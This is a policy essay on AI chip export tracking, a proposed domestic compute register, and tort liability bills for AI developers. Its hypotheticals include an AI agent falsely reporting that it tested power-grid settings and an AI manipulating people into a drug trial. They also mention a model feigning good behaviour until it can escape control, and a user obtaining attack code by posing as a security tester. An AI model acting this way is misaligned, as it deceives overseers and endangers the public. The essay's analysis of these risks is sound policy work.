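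Most estimates of the total smuggling trade come from the press and from groups that want tighter controls. The advocacy organisation FDD Action endorses the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, a rate similar to the CAIS Action Fund's estimate of 140,000 for all of 2024. FDD Action also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Neither claim is an official finding. Together with the indictments, they make it very likely that smuggling is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

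Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, more than six times the smuggling estimate for 2024, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released in November. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its shipments. A location check would not have prevented these sales, because the chips would have been where their licences allowed.

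### Chipmakers' objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). "Potentially infeasible" has since become harder to defend, because Nvidia now requires overseas cloud providers to install its own location software. "Untested" is fairer, because Nvidia has not shown publicly how the software performs against someone trying to deceive it.

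The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a second complaint, that security mechanisms would need extra components, use more power and slow the chips down, and that even a small loss of performance adds up in a large data centre. This was a reasonable worry about an open-ended mandate, but the later drafts largely address it. They do not direct Commerce to require new hardware, or anything that hinders a chip's functions, and an audit adds nothing to the chip. Commerce would also have to weigh performance and new vulnerabilities before adding stronger mechanisms.

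The Townhall columnist, a former congressman, objects on commercial grounds. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

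The comparison suits the AI Overwatch Act, which bans sales, better than the Chip Security Act, which mainly attaches conditions to them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act present it as a way to sell more chips. Under the June text, Commerce must recommend any changes that would let companies export more flexibly to countries where the chips carry security mechanisms. The argument has some merit, but CBO expects the bill to lead Commerce to refuse more licences. The Huawei figure is more troubling for tracking in general. It covers six months and is nearly three times the output that the CAIS Action Fund estimated for a full year. If it is right, a growing share of the world's AI chips will be outside any American register, whatever the register requires.

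Enforcement is a further doubt, which supporters of strict controls can share. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. FDD Action answers that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale without help from technology. Both points can be true, since a failed check is useful only if somebody follows it up. CBO expects the bill to add work for ten full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those ten would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress, which would leave few people to inspect warehouses in places such as Johor.

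### What a domestic register would add

If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and every mechanism worked, the Commerce Department could learn that a chip sold to a customer in Malaysia was still there, but it would learn nothing about a company in Ohio that had bought 30,000 chips and was training a frontier model on them. The June text does not direct the secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, and its record-keeping power covers only chips that go abroad. Officials could estimate how many chips remained in the country by subtracting exports from Nvidia's total sales, but they would not know who had them.

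The omission follows from the sponsors' aim of keeping chips from the Chinese military. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast speaks of "winning the AI Arms Race". From that point of view, an American company with a large cluster is an asset, but a safety regulator has to consider it a possible source of danger. Most frontier developers are American, so a system that excludes domestic chips leaves out the projects such a regulator would most need to know about.

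A domestic register would list the owner, operator and site of each large cluster in the United States, along with the number and type of its chips, and would record sales and transfers. To show what developers were training, it would need two additions from the Biden-era rules. Developers would report planned training runs above a threshold, and cloud providers would identify customers who rented enough capacity for such a run, including Americans, whom the earlier rules left out. Officials could then compare the records and, if a company with a large cluster had reported no training run, ask what the chips were for. The company might have an innocent explanation, but officials would not know to ask without the register.

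The order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second would miss this cluster. A threshold of 10^19, equivalent to about 10,000 H100 chips, would catch it, and a cluster just below that threshold would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. The lower threshold would still exempt universities and nearly all start-ups. The reports would also amount to a detailed map of the country's most valuable data centres, which foreign spies would want, so Congress would need to restrict access to it.

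Commerce could not create such a register under its export powers alone, which cover only goods and technology going to foreign countries or foreign people. It would need either a new statute or a return to the Defense Production Act. Congress could take much of the text for a statute from Commerce's 2024 proposal, including the quarterly timetable and the advance notice of large training runs.

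## When a developer must pay for harm

Officials could learn from a domestic register who was training a frontier model, but the register would give the developer no new reason to train it carefully. Liability might provide one, depending on what a victim must prove and how much money the developer could lose.

### Three standards

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If spending $1 million would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, the precaution saves $5 million on average, so a careful company would pay for it. Juries rarely hear the formula, and judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

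Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. The defect can be a manufacturing error in a single item, or a flaw in the design or warnings of a whole product line. Liability for manufacturing errors is strict, so a bottler must pay for harm from an exploding bottle however careful it was. Design claims are often called strict too, but they are usually closer to negligence because the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits.

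Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires no fault and no defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the resulting injuries, even after taking every reasonable precaution. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of tort law that courts often follow, limits the rule to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes care. Weil wants courts to apply the rule to powerful AI systems that their makers do not understand.

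For now, negligence is the only one of these standards that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 Yale Journal on Regulation article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

### One attack on a hospital

Suppose a subscriber gets a frontier model to write working attack code by claiming to be a professional security tester. He uses the code to lock a hospital network's computers. The hospital spends $5 million restoring its systems and loses $15 million in revenue. A patient suffers an injury worth $10 million in damages because the staff cannot see her allergy records. The attacker is abroad and has no money, so the hospital and the patient sue the developer.

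| Standard | What they must prove about the developer | Main difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It did not take reasonable care | Showing what a careful developer would have done |
| Product liability | It sold or distributed a defective product | The model may not be a "product", and the fault may lie in the company's monitoring |
| Strict liability | Its activity was abnormally dangerous | The danger came from a criminal's misuse |

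Under negligence, the court first decides whether the developer owed the plaintiffs a duty of care. People ordinarily owe one when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but courts make exceptions when the harm results from someone else's crime or recklessness. A car dealer, for instance, need not check that its customers have valid licences. Yet Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A model that can write attack code falls somewhere between these two cases, and the law is still unsettled on where. Some people in the industry think that developers of general-purpose models should owe no duty of care for misuse. Ramakrishnan considers that view indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit the duty.

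Suppose the court finds a duty, and the developer ran the usual safety tests but ignored internal reports that the security-tester story often worked. Weil thinks a developer that completes the standard tests is unlikely to be liable when a user gets around the safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. In his view, courts examine particular precautions and not the decision to deploy the model at all, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether he needed such a large car.

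Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly markets a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to prevent. Developers argued instead that their precautions were reasonable. His account of the law is more convincing, but plaintiffs would still need internal records and expert witnesses. Many experts have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models.

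To lighten that burden, he would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to kill himself. This would help the hospital less, because it is debatable whether the model malfunctioned. A human consultant who believed the attacker's story might have written the same code without committing a crime.

A product liability claim would fail if the court decided that a hosted model was a service. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in 2025. The hospital could not allege a manufacturing defect, since every subscriber uses the same model, and a claim of failure to warn would be weak because a warning probably would not have discouraged the attacker. The hospital would have to argue that the design was defective. California's rule would help it, because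 once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed substantially to the harm, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But if the real failure was in how the company monitored accounts, a claim about the model's design would not address it.

Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it would not apply if the attacker had stolen the model's weights. It probably would not apply to an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in either, though negligence can apply in both cases.

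Strict liability would be the hardest claim to win. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, including guns, because the danger lies in what the buyer does. Using frontier models may also soon be too common to count as an unusual activity. Weil's analogy with a tiger fits a model that hacks a hospital without being told to better than it fits a person misusing a model. Congress or a state legislature could extend strict liability to misuse, but it would have to define which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Running a whole cyberattack might qualify and finding a flaw in simple code should not, but many abilities fall between the two.

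### Causation, crime and lost money

Under any of the three standards, the plaintiffs must show that the attack would not have happened without the model. The developer will answer that the attacker could have used a rival model or bought the code from other criminals. The developer's records of the attacker's conversations with the model may settle the point. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would probably have no such records, and the hospital might never learn which model he had used.

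In a negligence case, the plaintiffs must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer tested too little, they have to show that more testing would have led it to block the attack. Weil thinks this will defeat many claims, since nobody can reliably trace why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Courts went further for asbestos victims, who could rarely prove which company's fibres had made them ill. Judges could do the same for victims of AI, but a developer deciding today how much to spend on safety can't be sure that they will.

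Under the Restatement, a developer can still be liable for harm caused by an attacker's crime if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. A developer that installs safeguards against hackers can hardly claim that it could not foresee hacking.

Even then, the hospital might recover much less than the patient. Negligence law covers bodily injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. The patient's injury clearly qualifies, but the hospital's $15 million in lost revenue may not, and courts could disagree about whether locked data count as damaged property. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a criminal or fraudster would. A legislature could make the change more quickly by listing the losses that victims can recover.

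### Whether the threat of paying prevents harm

Advocates of liability as a safeguard assume that a developer knows more about its model than any regulator, will spend money on safety to avoid paying damages, and can pay what it owes. They also assume that victims will sue and win. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell concluded that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends largely on such conditions. Liability does well where companies understand the risks better than officials do. It also costs less to administer, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation does better where victims often fail to sue or those who cause the harm cannot pay.

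The assumption about knowledge is the strongest of the four, although even the companies don't understand some of the worst risks well, such as a model escaping human control. Large companies also employ lawyers and accountants to estimate what a lawsuit might cost, so they probably respond to the threat of one. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing offers some legal protection under negligence, but not under strict liability. Better testing makes an accident less likely under either rule. A chief executive who believes that the first company to build a superhuman system will dominate the industry may discount both arguments.

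The hospital case shows how doubtful it is that victims will win. If they recover in only half the cases where a developer is at fault, the developer can expect to pay for only half the harm. Strict liability helps because victims don't have to prove the developer was careless. It also makes the developer consider whether to release a model at all. Weil thinks courts applying negligence will seldom examine this choice, which is his main reason for preferring strict liability.

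### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

The assumption that the developer can pay fails for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm and its developer is worth $20 billion. A court can take no more than the developer has, so under strict liability:

expected harm = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

expected liability = 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

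A precaution costing $300 million would halve the chance of the disaster and save society $500 million on average, so the developer ought to buy it. But the developer's expected liability would fall by only $100 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $60 billion to lose.

Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Shavell showed in 1986 that the problem is often less severe under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. In this example, if a court would find the developer careless without the precaution, taking it would remove the developer's whole $200 million of expected liability. The developer still wouldn't spend $300 million on the precaution, but it would spend $150 million, which it wouldn't do under strict liability.

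Ramakrishnan relies on this difference to argue against strict liability for catastrophic harm, but he slightly overstates what negligence can do. In one example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage. He writes that negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt even the most thorough of three safety programmes, which costs $200 million. But the chance of disaster without precautions is 2 per cent, so the developer's expected liability is at most $100 million. Liability alone would not make a $200 million programme worth buying under either rule.

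Larger companies face the same problem with larger disasters. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets loses everything whether its model destroys $1 trillion of property or $5 trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the less destructive outcome. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may even take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to cover the damages before the case reaches judgment.

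### Ways to put more money at stake

A law could require developers to carry insurance. In the example, $40 billion of coverage on top of the developer's own $20 billion would put $60 billion at stake, just enough to make the $300 million precaution worthwhile. Most of the saving from the precaution would reach the developer through a lower premium. Insurance has this effect only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same price, insurance can weaken the incentive to take precautions.

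Insurers are far from selling such cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These apply to ordinary business policies, and a developer could still negotiate its own cover. But $40 billion is eighty times the $500 million of private insurance that American law requires for a large nuclear power plant, and insurers have had decades to study them.

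In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Someone would first have to estimate the most harm each model could do, which Weil acknowledges probably depends on advances in testing.

His most original proposal is for courts to add punitive damages in near misses, where a model causes a harm that its developer can pay for but that could easily have been a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, has trouble finding volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. The injured volunteers could sue, and the award would also reflect the danger of a deceptive system doing something far worse.

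In the example above, $80 billion of the possible harm would go unpaid. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, that is an expected $800 million. If there are twenty near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 20 per cent, and punitive damages of $4 billion for each one would make up the $800 million. The developer could pay that, and a precaution that halved both risks would now save it $500 million in expected damages. With only two near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $40 billion, twice what the company is worth.

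The precaution must also reduce near misses. If it prevented only the catastrophe, the developer would save $100 million, as before. The developer might do better to suppress the small, embarrassing failures and leave the large danger alone. Weil accepted, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that his scheme can deter only large incidents that are linked to more likely small ones.

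Courts would find the awards hard to calculate and defend. Experts could easily disagree over whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, which would change the right award from $4 billion to $400 million. Under present law, punitive damages also require outrageous or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional, and $4 billion would be 400 times the injured patient's $10 million. The Court has also said that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A legislature could instead create a civil penalty for near misses, which would need its own limits but would not depend on the size of one victim's loss.

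Joint and several liability lets a victim collect all of her damages from any one of the parties liable for the harm. Suppose a jury blames the hacker for 80 per cent of the patient's injury and the developer for 20 per cent. If each owes only its own share, she gets $2 million from the developer and nothing from the hacker. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10 million from the developer. In a catastrophe, a rich cloud provider might have to pay what the developer could not, so it would have reason to insist on safety measures before renting out its chips. But a company could also become liable for a model it barely understands. A careful legislature would limit the rule to companies that could have prevented the harm, and exclude others, such as a hobbyist who built a free app on someone else's model.

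Nuclear power offers a model for sharing losses across an industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the reactor operators contribute to a common fund, so victims can count on more money than one operator could provide. The operators' combined liability is capped, recently at about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about losses above that.

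A similar pool for AI might compensate victims better but prevent less harm. If five developers each promised $10 billion, victims of the $100 billion disaster would have $50 billion to share instead of $20 billion. But the developer that caused it would pay only $10 billion, so halving the chance of the disaster would save that developer only $50 million. Even if the five companies acted together, they would save $250 million, less than the precaution costs. Weil rejects the cap for this reason, and adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not a frontier model. A pool would prevent more harm if the cap were higher and riskier developers contributed more.

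### Objections and replies

An AI disaster may be so large that no court is left to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would not be feasible. His near-miss damages are meant to make developers pay for some of that harm in advance, while courts still work. He concedes that they would fail against dangers that give little warning, such as a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. If such dangers turn out to be the main ones, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. Anyone who already thinks these dangers are likely has a reason to want regulation before release now.

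Liability may also make developers secretive. If a company investigates a danger, plaintiffs can use its records to prove that it knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability would not solve the problem, since evidence that a model can cause harm would still be costly to its maker. He suggests extra damages for a developer that fails to look for harm and disclose it, or that does not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could also be personally liable. These measures would help, but he doubts they would be enough. He also wants outside experts or officials to have legal power to check a developer's work before harm occurs.

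In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks liability alone is inadequate because models are acquiring highly dangerous capabilities. Weil still gives liability the leading role, as he did in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). They disagree more about how much lawsuits can do to prevent a disaster than about ordinary accidents. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on catastrophic harm, because Weil's near-miss scheme works only if warnings come before a disaster, and there may not be any.

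Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would burden smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defends the states' role. One advantage of liability for small companies is that a developer whose model harms nobody pays no damages. It may still have to pay for lawyers and insurance, though, and a large company can spread those costs over more customers. But a start-up worth $50 million can't pay more than that in damages, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster, however large the disaster, gives it an expected liability of only $500,000. Liability therefore deters small developers of dangerous models the least, and exempting them from an insurance requirement just because they are small is risky.

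Open-weight developers have a stronger objection to strict liability, because they cannot control downloaded copies. Published weights also let independent researchers study a model's inner workings and help defenders find flaws in their own systems. Strict liability would make developers pay for harm without considering these benefits, whereas a court applying negligence could weigh both. One reason not to be too lenient is that, if victims can seldom prove which open-weight model an attacker used, a developer can reduce its chance of being sued by choosing this riskier form of release.

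The same imbalance affects closed models. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses may train its model to refuse questions about doses, even though most people who ask are trying to take their medicine safely. Liability similarly drove some vaccine makers out of the market, and Congress eventually had to shield manufacturers from it. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to bear the cost. But developers don't collect all the benefits, since a patient who gets an early diagnosis from a chatbot gains far more than the subscription price.

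Shavell and Weil would address this by combining strict liability with subsidies for useful activities. A general subsidy would not solve the medicine problem, because the developer could take the money and still refuse the question. Ramakrishnan points out that the subsidy would have to reward particular answers, which no agency could easily administer. It seems more practical to apply negligence to everyday uses and strict liability only to listed catastrophic abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Few people would lose a useful service, but the rule would change a developer's behaviour only if the developer had enough money or insurance at stake.

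## The liability bills

Negligence law may already let a victim sue a careless AI developer, but the victim could struggle to prove the case and then to collect damages. Some lawmakers and advocates have drafted bills to make such suits easier, and others have drafted bills to block some of those suits.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophes however careful they had been. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025 to create a federal product liability claim against makers of AI systems of any size. A few months earlier,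 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced the *RISE Act of 2025*, which would instead protect some developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure.

| | ARCH Act | Product Liability Act | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Victims, alone or as a class; state attorney general | Anyone the state's product law allows | Individuals, classes of individuals, state and federal attorneys general | Creates no new claim |
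| Whom | Frontier developers only | Developers, distributors and deployers | Developers; deployers in some cases | Shields developers |
| For what harm | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Whatever the state's product law covers | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, distress | Errors when licensed professionals use AI for clients |
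| Standard | Strict liability | Defect, under state tests plus new factors | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Immunity unless reckless or wilful |
| Main defence | The model did not cause the harm | Someone else substantially altered the model | Someone else's modification was the sole cause | The developer met the disclosure conditions |
| Remedies | Damages; injunctions and penalties for the attorney general | Those of state product law | Damages, injunctions, legal costs; penalties for the U.S. attorney general | None |
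| Time to sue | Six years from discovery | Set by state law | Four years from discovery | Set by existing law |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and lawsuits over chatbots have begun to test whether AI is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued a chatbot company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 the trial judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. At that early stage, she declined to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. She also kept Google, which had ties to the company, in the case.

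The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it.

The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court in August 2025. The case concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose system much closer to the models in the frontier bills. The parents allege a defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence in connection with their son's suicide. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and argued that the boy had misused ChatGPT. By the end of that year, the court had not decided whether ChatGPT was a product.

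Both cases involve harm to the person using the chatbot. In a catastrophe, most victims would be people who had never used it, and neither case settles what a developer owes them.

### The two product bills

The Product Liability Act would classify frontier models as products. A developer could no longer argue that a hosted model is a service, and harmful outputs would count as part of the product. The hospital in the earlier example could at least bring its claim about the model's design. But the act leaves everything else to existing state law. A state that requires a sale before a product claim might still exclude harm from an internal test, and a state that denies compensation for purely financial loss could continue to do so.

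To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider its controls, its security and the testing before release. It would ask whether a person could have understood and stopped the model in time. An off switch would not protect the developer if the system worked too fast for anyone to use it. The court would also ask whether the developer had tested its controls under realistic conditions, and whether the testers had enough independence and access to find problems.

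The act deals well with the difficulty of getting evidence. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and records of the model's behaviour for six years after release. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could infer that they would have counted against the developer. Developers would therefore have less reason to avoid putting dangers in writing. They would also gain less by not looking for dangers, because poor testing can itself suggest a defect.

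A developer could avoid liability by proving that a third party had altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change that the developer should have known releasing the model would allow. Developers of open-weight models could rarely use this defence, because people often remove the safeguards from such models.

The act defines its terms very broadly. It covers anyone who develops or controls a frontier model, even if they have never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or severe psychological harm without meaningful human control. Most chatbots would probably qualify. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses a model for their own purposes, so a two-person accounting firm could in principle be jointly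 liable with the developer. The firm would have to be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold it responsible.

The AI LEAD Act is broader still, covering any software that uses statistical or other computational methods to help make predictions or decisions, which might include a sales forecast in a spreadsheet. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The bill's strict liability provision would also make a developer liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when used or foreseeably misused.

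To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a frontier model, usually only an outside expert could show this. The bill does not require such proof for the strict liability claim, so most lawyers would plead both claims. Courts would then have to decide what "defective" means without an alternative design for comparison and with little guidance from the bill.

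The sponsors intended the bill for businesses as well as consumers, but the clause on who may sue lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. Courts ordinarily read "individual" to mean a human being, so the patient in the hospital example could sue under the act, but the hospital would probably have to rely on state law. Congress could correct this by replacing the word "individual".

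The provision on insolvent developers matters most in a catastrophe. If a developer is not a party to the case because it is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim may hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. This gives victims another source of compensation, but a company using a model in the ordinary way could become liable for damages that had bankrupted the model's developer. The company's right to recover the money from the developer would then be worth little.

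Supporters say these rules are overdue. In statements published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Transparency Coalition points out that product liability and consumer protection law has covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill is open to that criticism because it holds recipe apps and frontier models to the same standard, and a compute threshold would address much of the concern. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg makes a narrower objection, that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, which may be unfair to defendants and violate due process. The Product Liability Act avoids this problem by covering only harm that occurs after it passes, including harm from older models.

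In 2025, 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the federal bill as a safety net of minimal protection. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill's status as introduced.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil wants courts to make this change, but a legislature could make it in one sentence. Victims would have to prove only that the model caused the harm. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

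Limiting strict liability to catastrophes seems sensible, since it leaves ordinary accidents to existing law. But deaths count towards the 100 even if they are scattered over twelve months and involve several of the same developer's models. If 500 million people use a chatbot, 100 deaths a year is one for every five million users. A developer whose model gives medical advice could reach 100 deaths without any single disaster, and would again have a reason to refuse questions about medicine doses. Counting only deaths from one event would avoid this.

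Victims' families would also find it hard to base a claim on scattered deaths. A widow suing over one death would have to show that the same developer's models had caused at least 99 others that year, or meet one of the alternative tests. The act allows class actions, which would help if the families could find each other.

Every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be jointly and severally liable. That includes the developer of an earlier model if someone trained the harmful one on its answers (distillation). The text does not require the original developer's consent, so a company whose rival copied its model this way might have to pay for a catastrophe the copy caused, unless it could show that its own part was too remote. Developers that publish weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, but it is unclear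 whether the act's general rule would still apply to them afterwards.

The act would exempt everyone else, including cloud providers, companies that build on a model, and users. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot properly test the model, and its draft would void those contracts. Exempt companies could still face ordinary negligence claims, so they would have some reason to be careful. But if a developer ran out of money, a rich cloud provider would not have to pay the remaining damages, and the act does not require developers to carry insurance.

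### Shields for developers

The RISE Act would protect a developer from liability for errors its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, testing and limits, and a model specification. The specification would include the hidden instructions the model receives, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The developer could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing.

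These disclosures would be valuable to safety researchers as well as doctors. The developer would lose its protection if it had acted recklessly or wilfully. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its protection only if the delay caused the harm.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's office says the bill does not create blanket immunity and leaves professionals responsible for their advice. That fairly describes a case in which a lawyer files a brief with invented citations. It is less reassuring when an engineer's error kills people who were never the engineer's clients, because the bill's shield covers the developer's civil liability for the error no matter who sues. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill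 Overview*.

The Illinois General Assembly considered the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), under which a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm would have to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to have helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or, without meaningful human intervention, have done something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its tests.

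Such a shield gives developers a reason to publish a protocol and some certainty about their risks. But SB 3444 set almost no standard for how good the protocol had to be, and a developer that stopped following it the day after release would have kept its protection. The numerical limit was also absurd, because if a developer carelessly released a model that acted alone and killed 99 people, their families could sue for negligence, but if it killed 100, no family could.

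OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He overstated the point, because reckless developers would still have been liable, but most victims would be able to prove only carelessness short of recklessness. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text of that bill, safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This is a statement of intent, so it would not by itself give a victim a claim.

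The Illinois Senate sent the liability shield bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* page. This usually happens when a bill misses a deadline. Illinois instead enacted a safety law that, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

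Other Illinois legislators tried to widen liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) closely resembles the AI LEAD Act and would allow claims for defective design, poor warnings and broken warranties. A House bill, HB 5044, would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm. EPIC (2026), a privacy group whose model bill was the basis for HB 5044, testified in favor of the bill in May.

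### Who would pay for one blackout

The four main bills would distribute the losses from the following hypothetical accident differently. An engineering firm uses an AI agent, which a software company built on a frontier model, to calculate new settings for the safety switches on a regional power grid. The agent reports that it has tested the settings when it has not, and a licensed engineer approves them. During a heatwave the switches fail, the grid collapses and 120 people die.

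The families of the 120 people killed claim $10 million for each death, or $1.2 billion in total. The power company and other businesses lose $2.8 billion in equipment and $6 billion in income. The model's developer has $3 billion, the software company has $400 million, and the engineering firm has $20 million of insurance. A large cloud company had resold access to the model.

| Bill | Who pays | What the victims must prove | Money available for $4 billion of death and property claims |
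|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developer | The model caused the harm | $3 billion |
| Product Liability Act | Developer, software company, engineering firm, perhaps the cloud company | A defect, and each defendant's part in causing the harm | $3.42 billion, or the full $4 billion with the cloud company |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or the deployers if it is insolvent and not in the case | Carelessness or a dangerous defect | $3 billion from the developer, but only individuals can sue |
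| RISE Act | Engineering firm, and perhaps the power company | Carelessness, under existing law | $20 million from the engineering firm |

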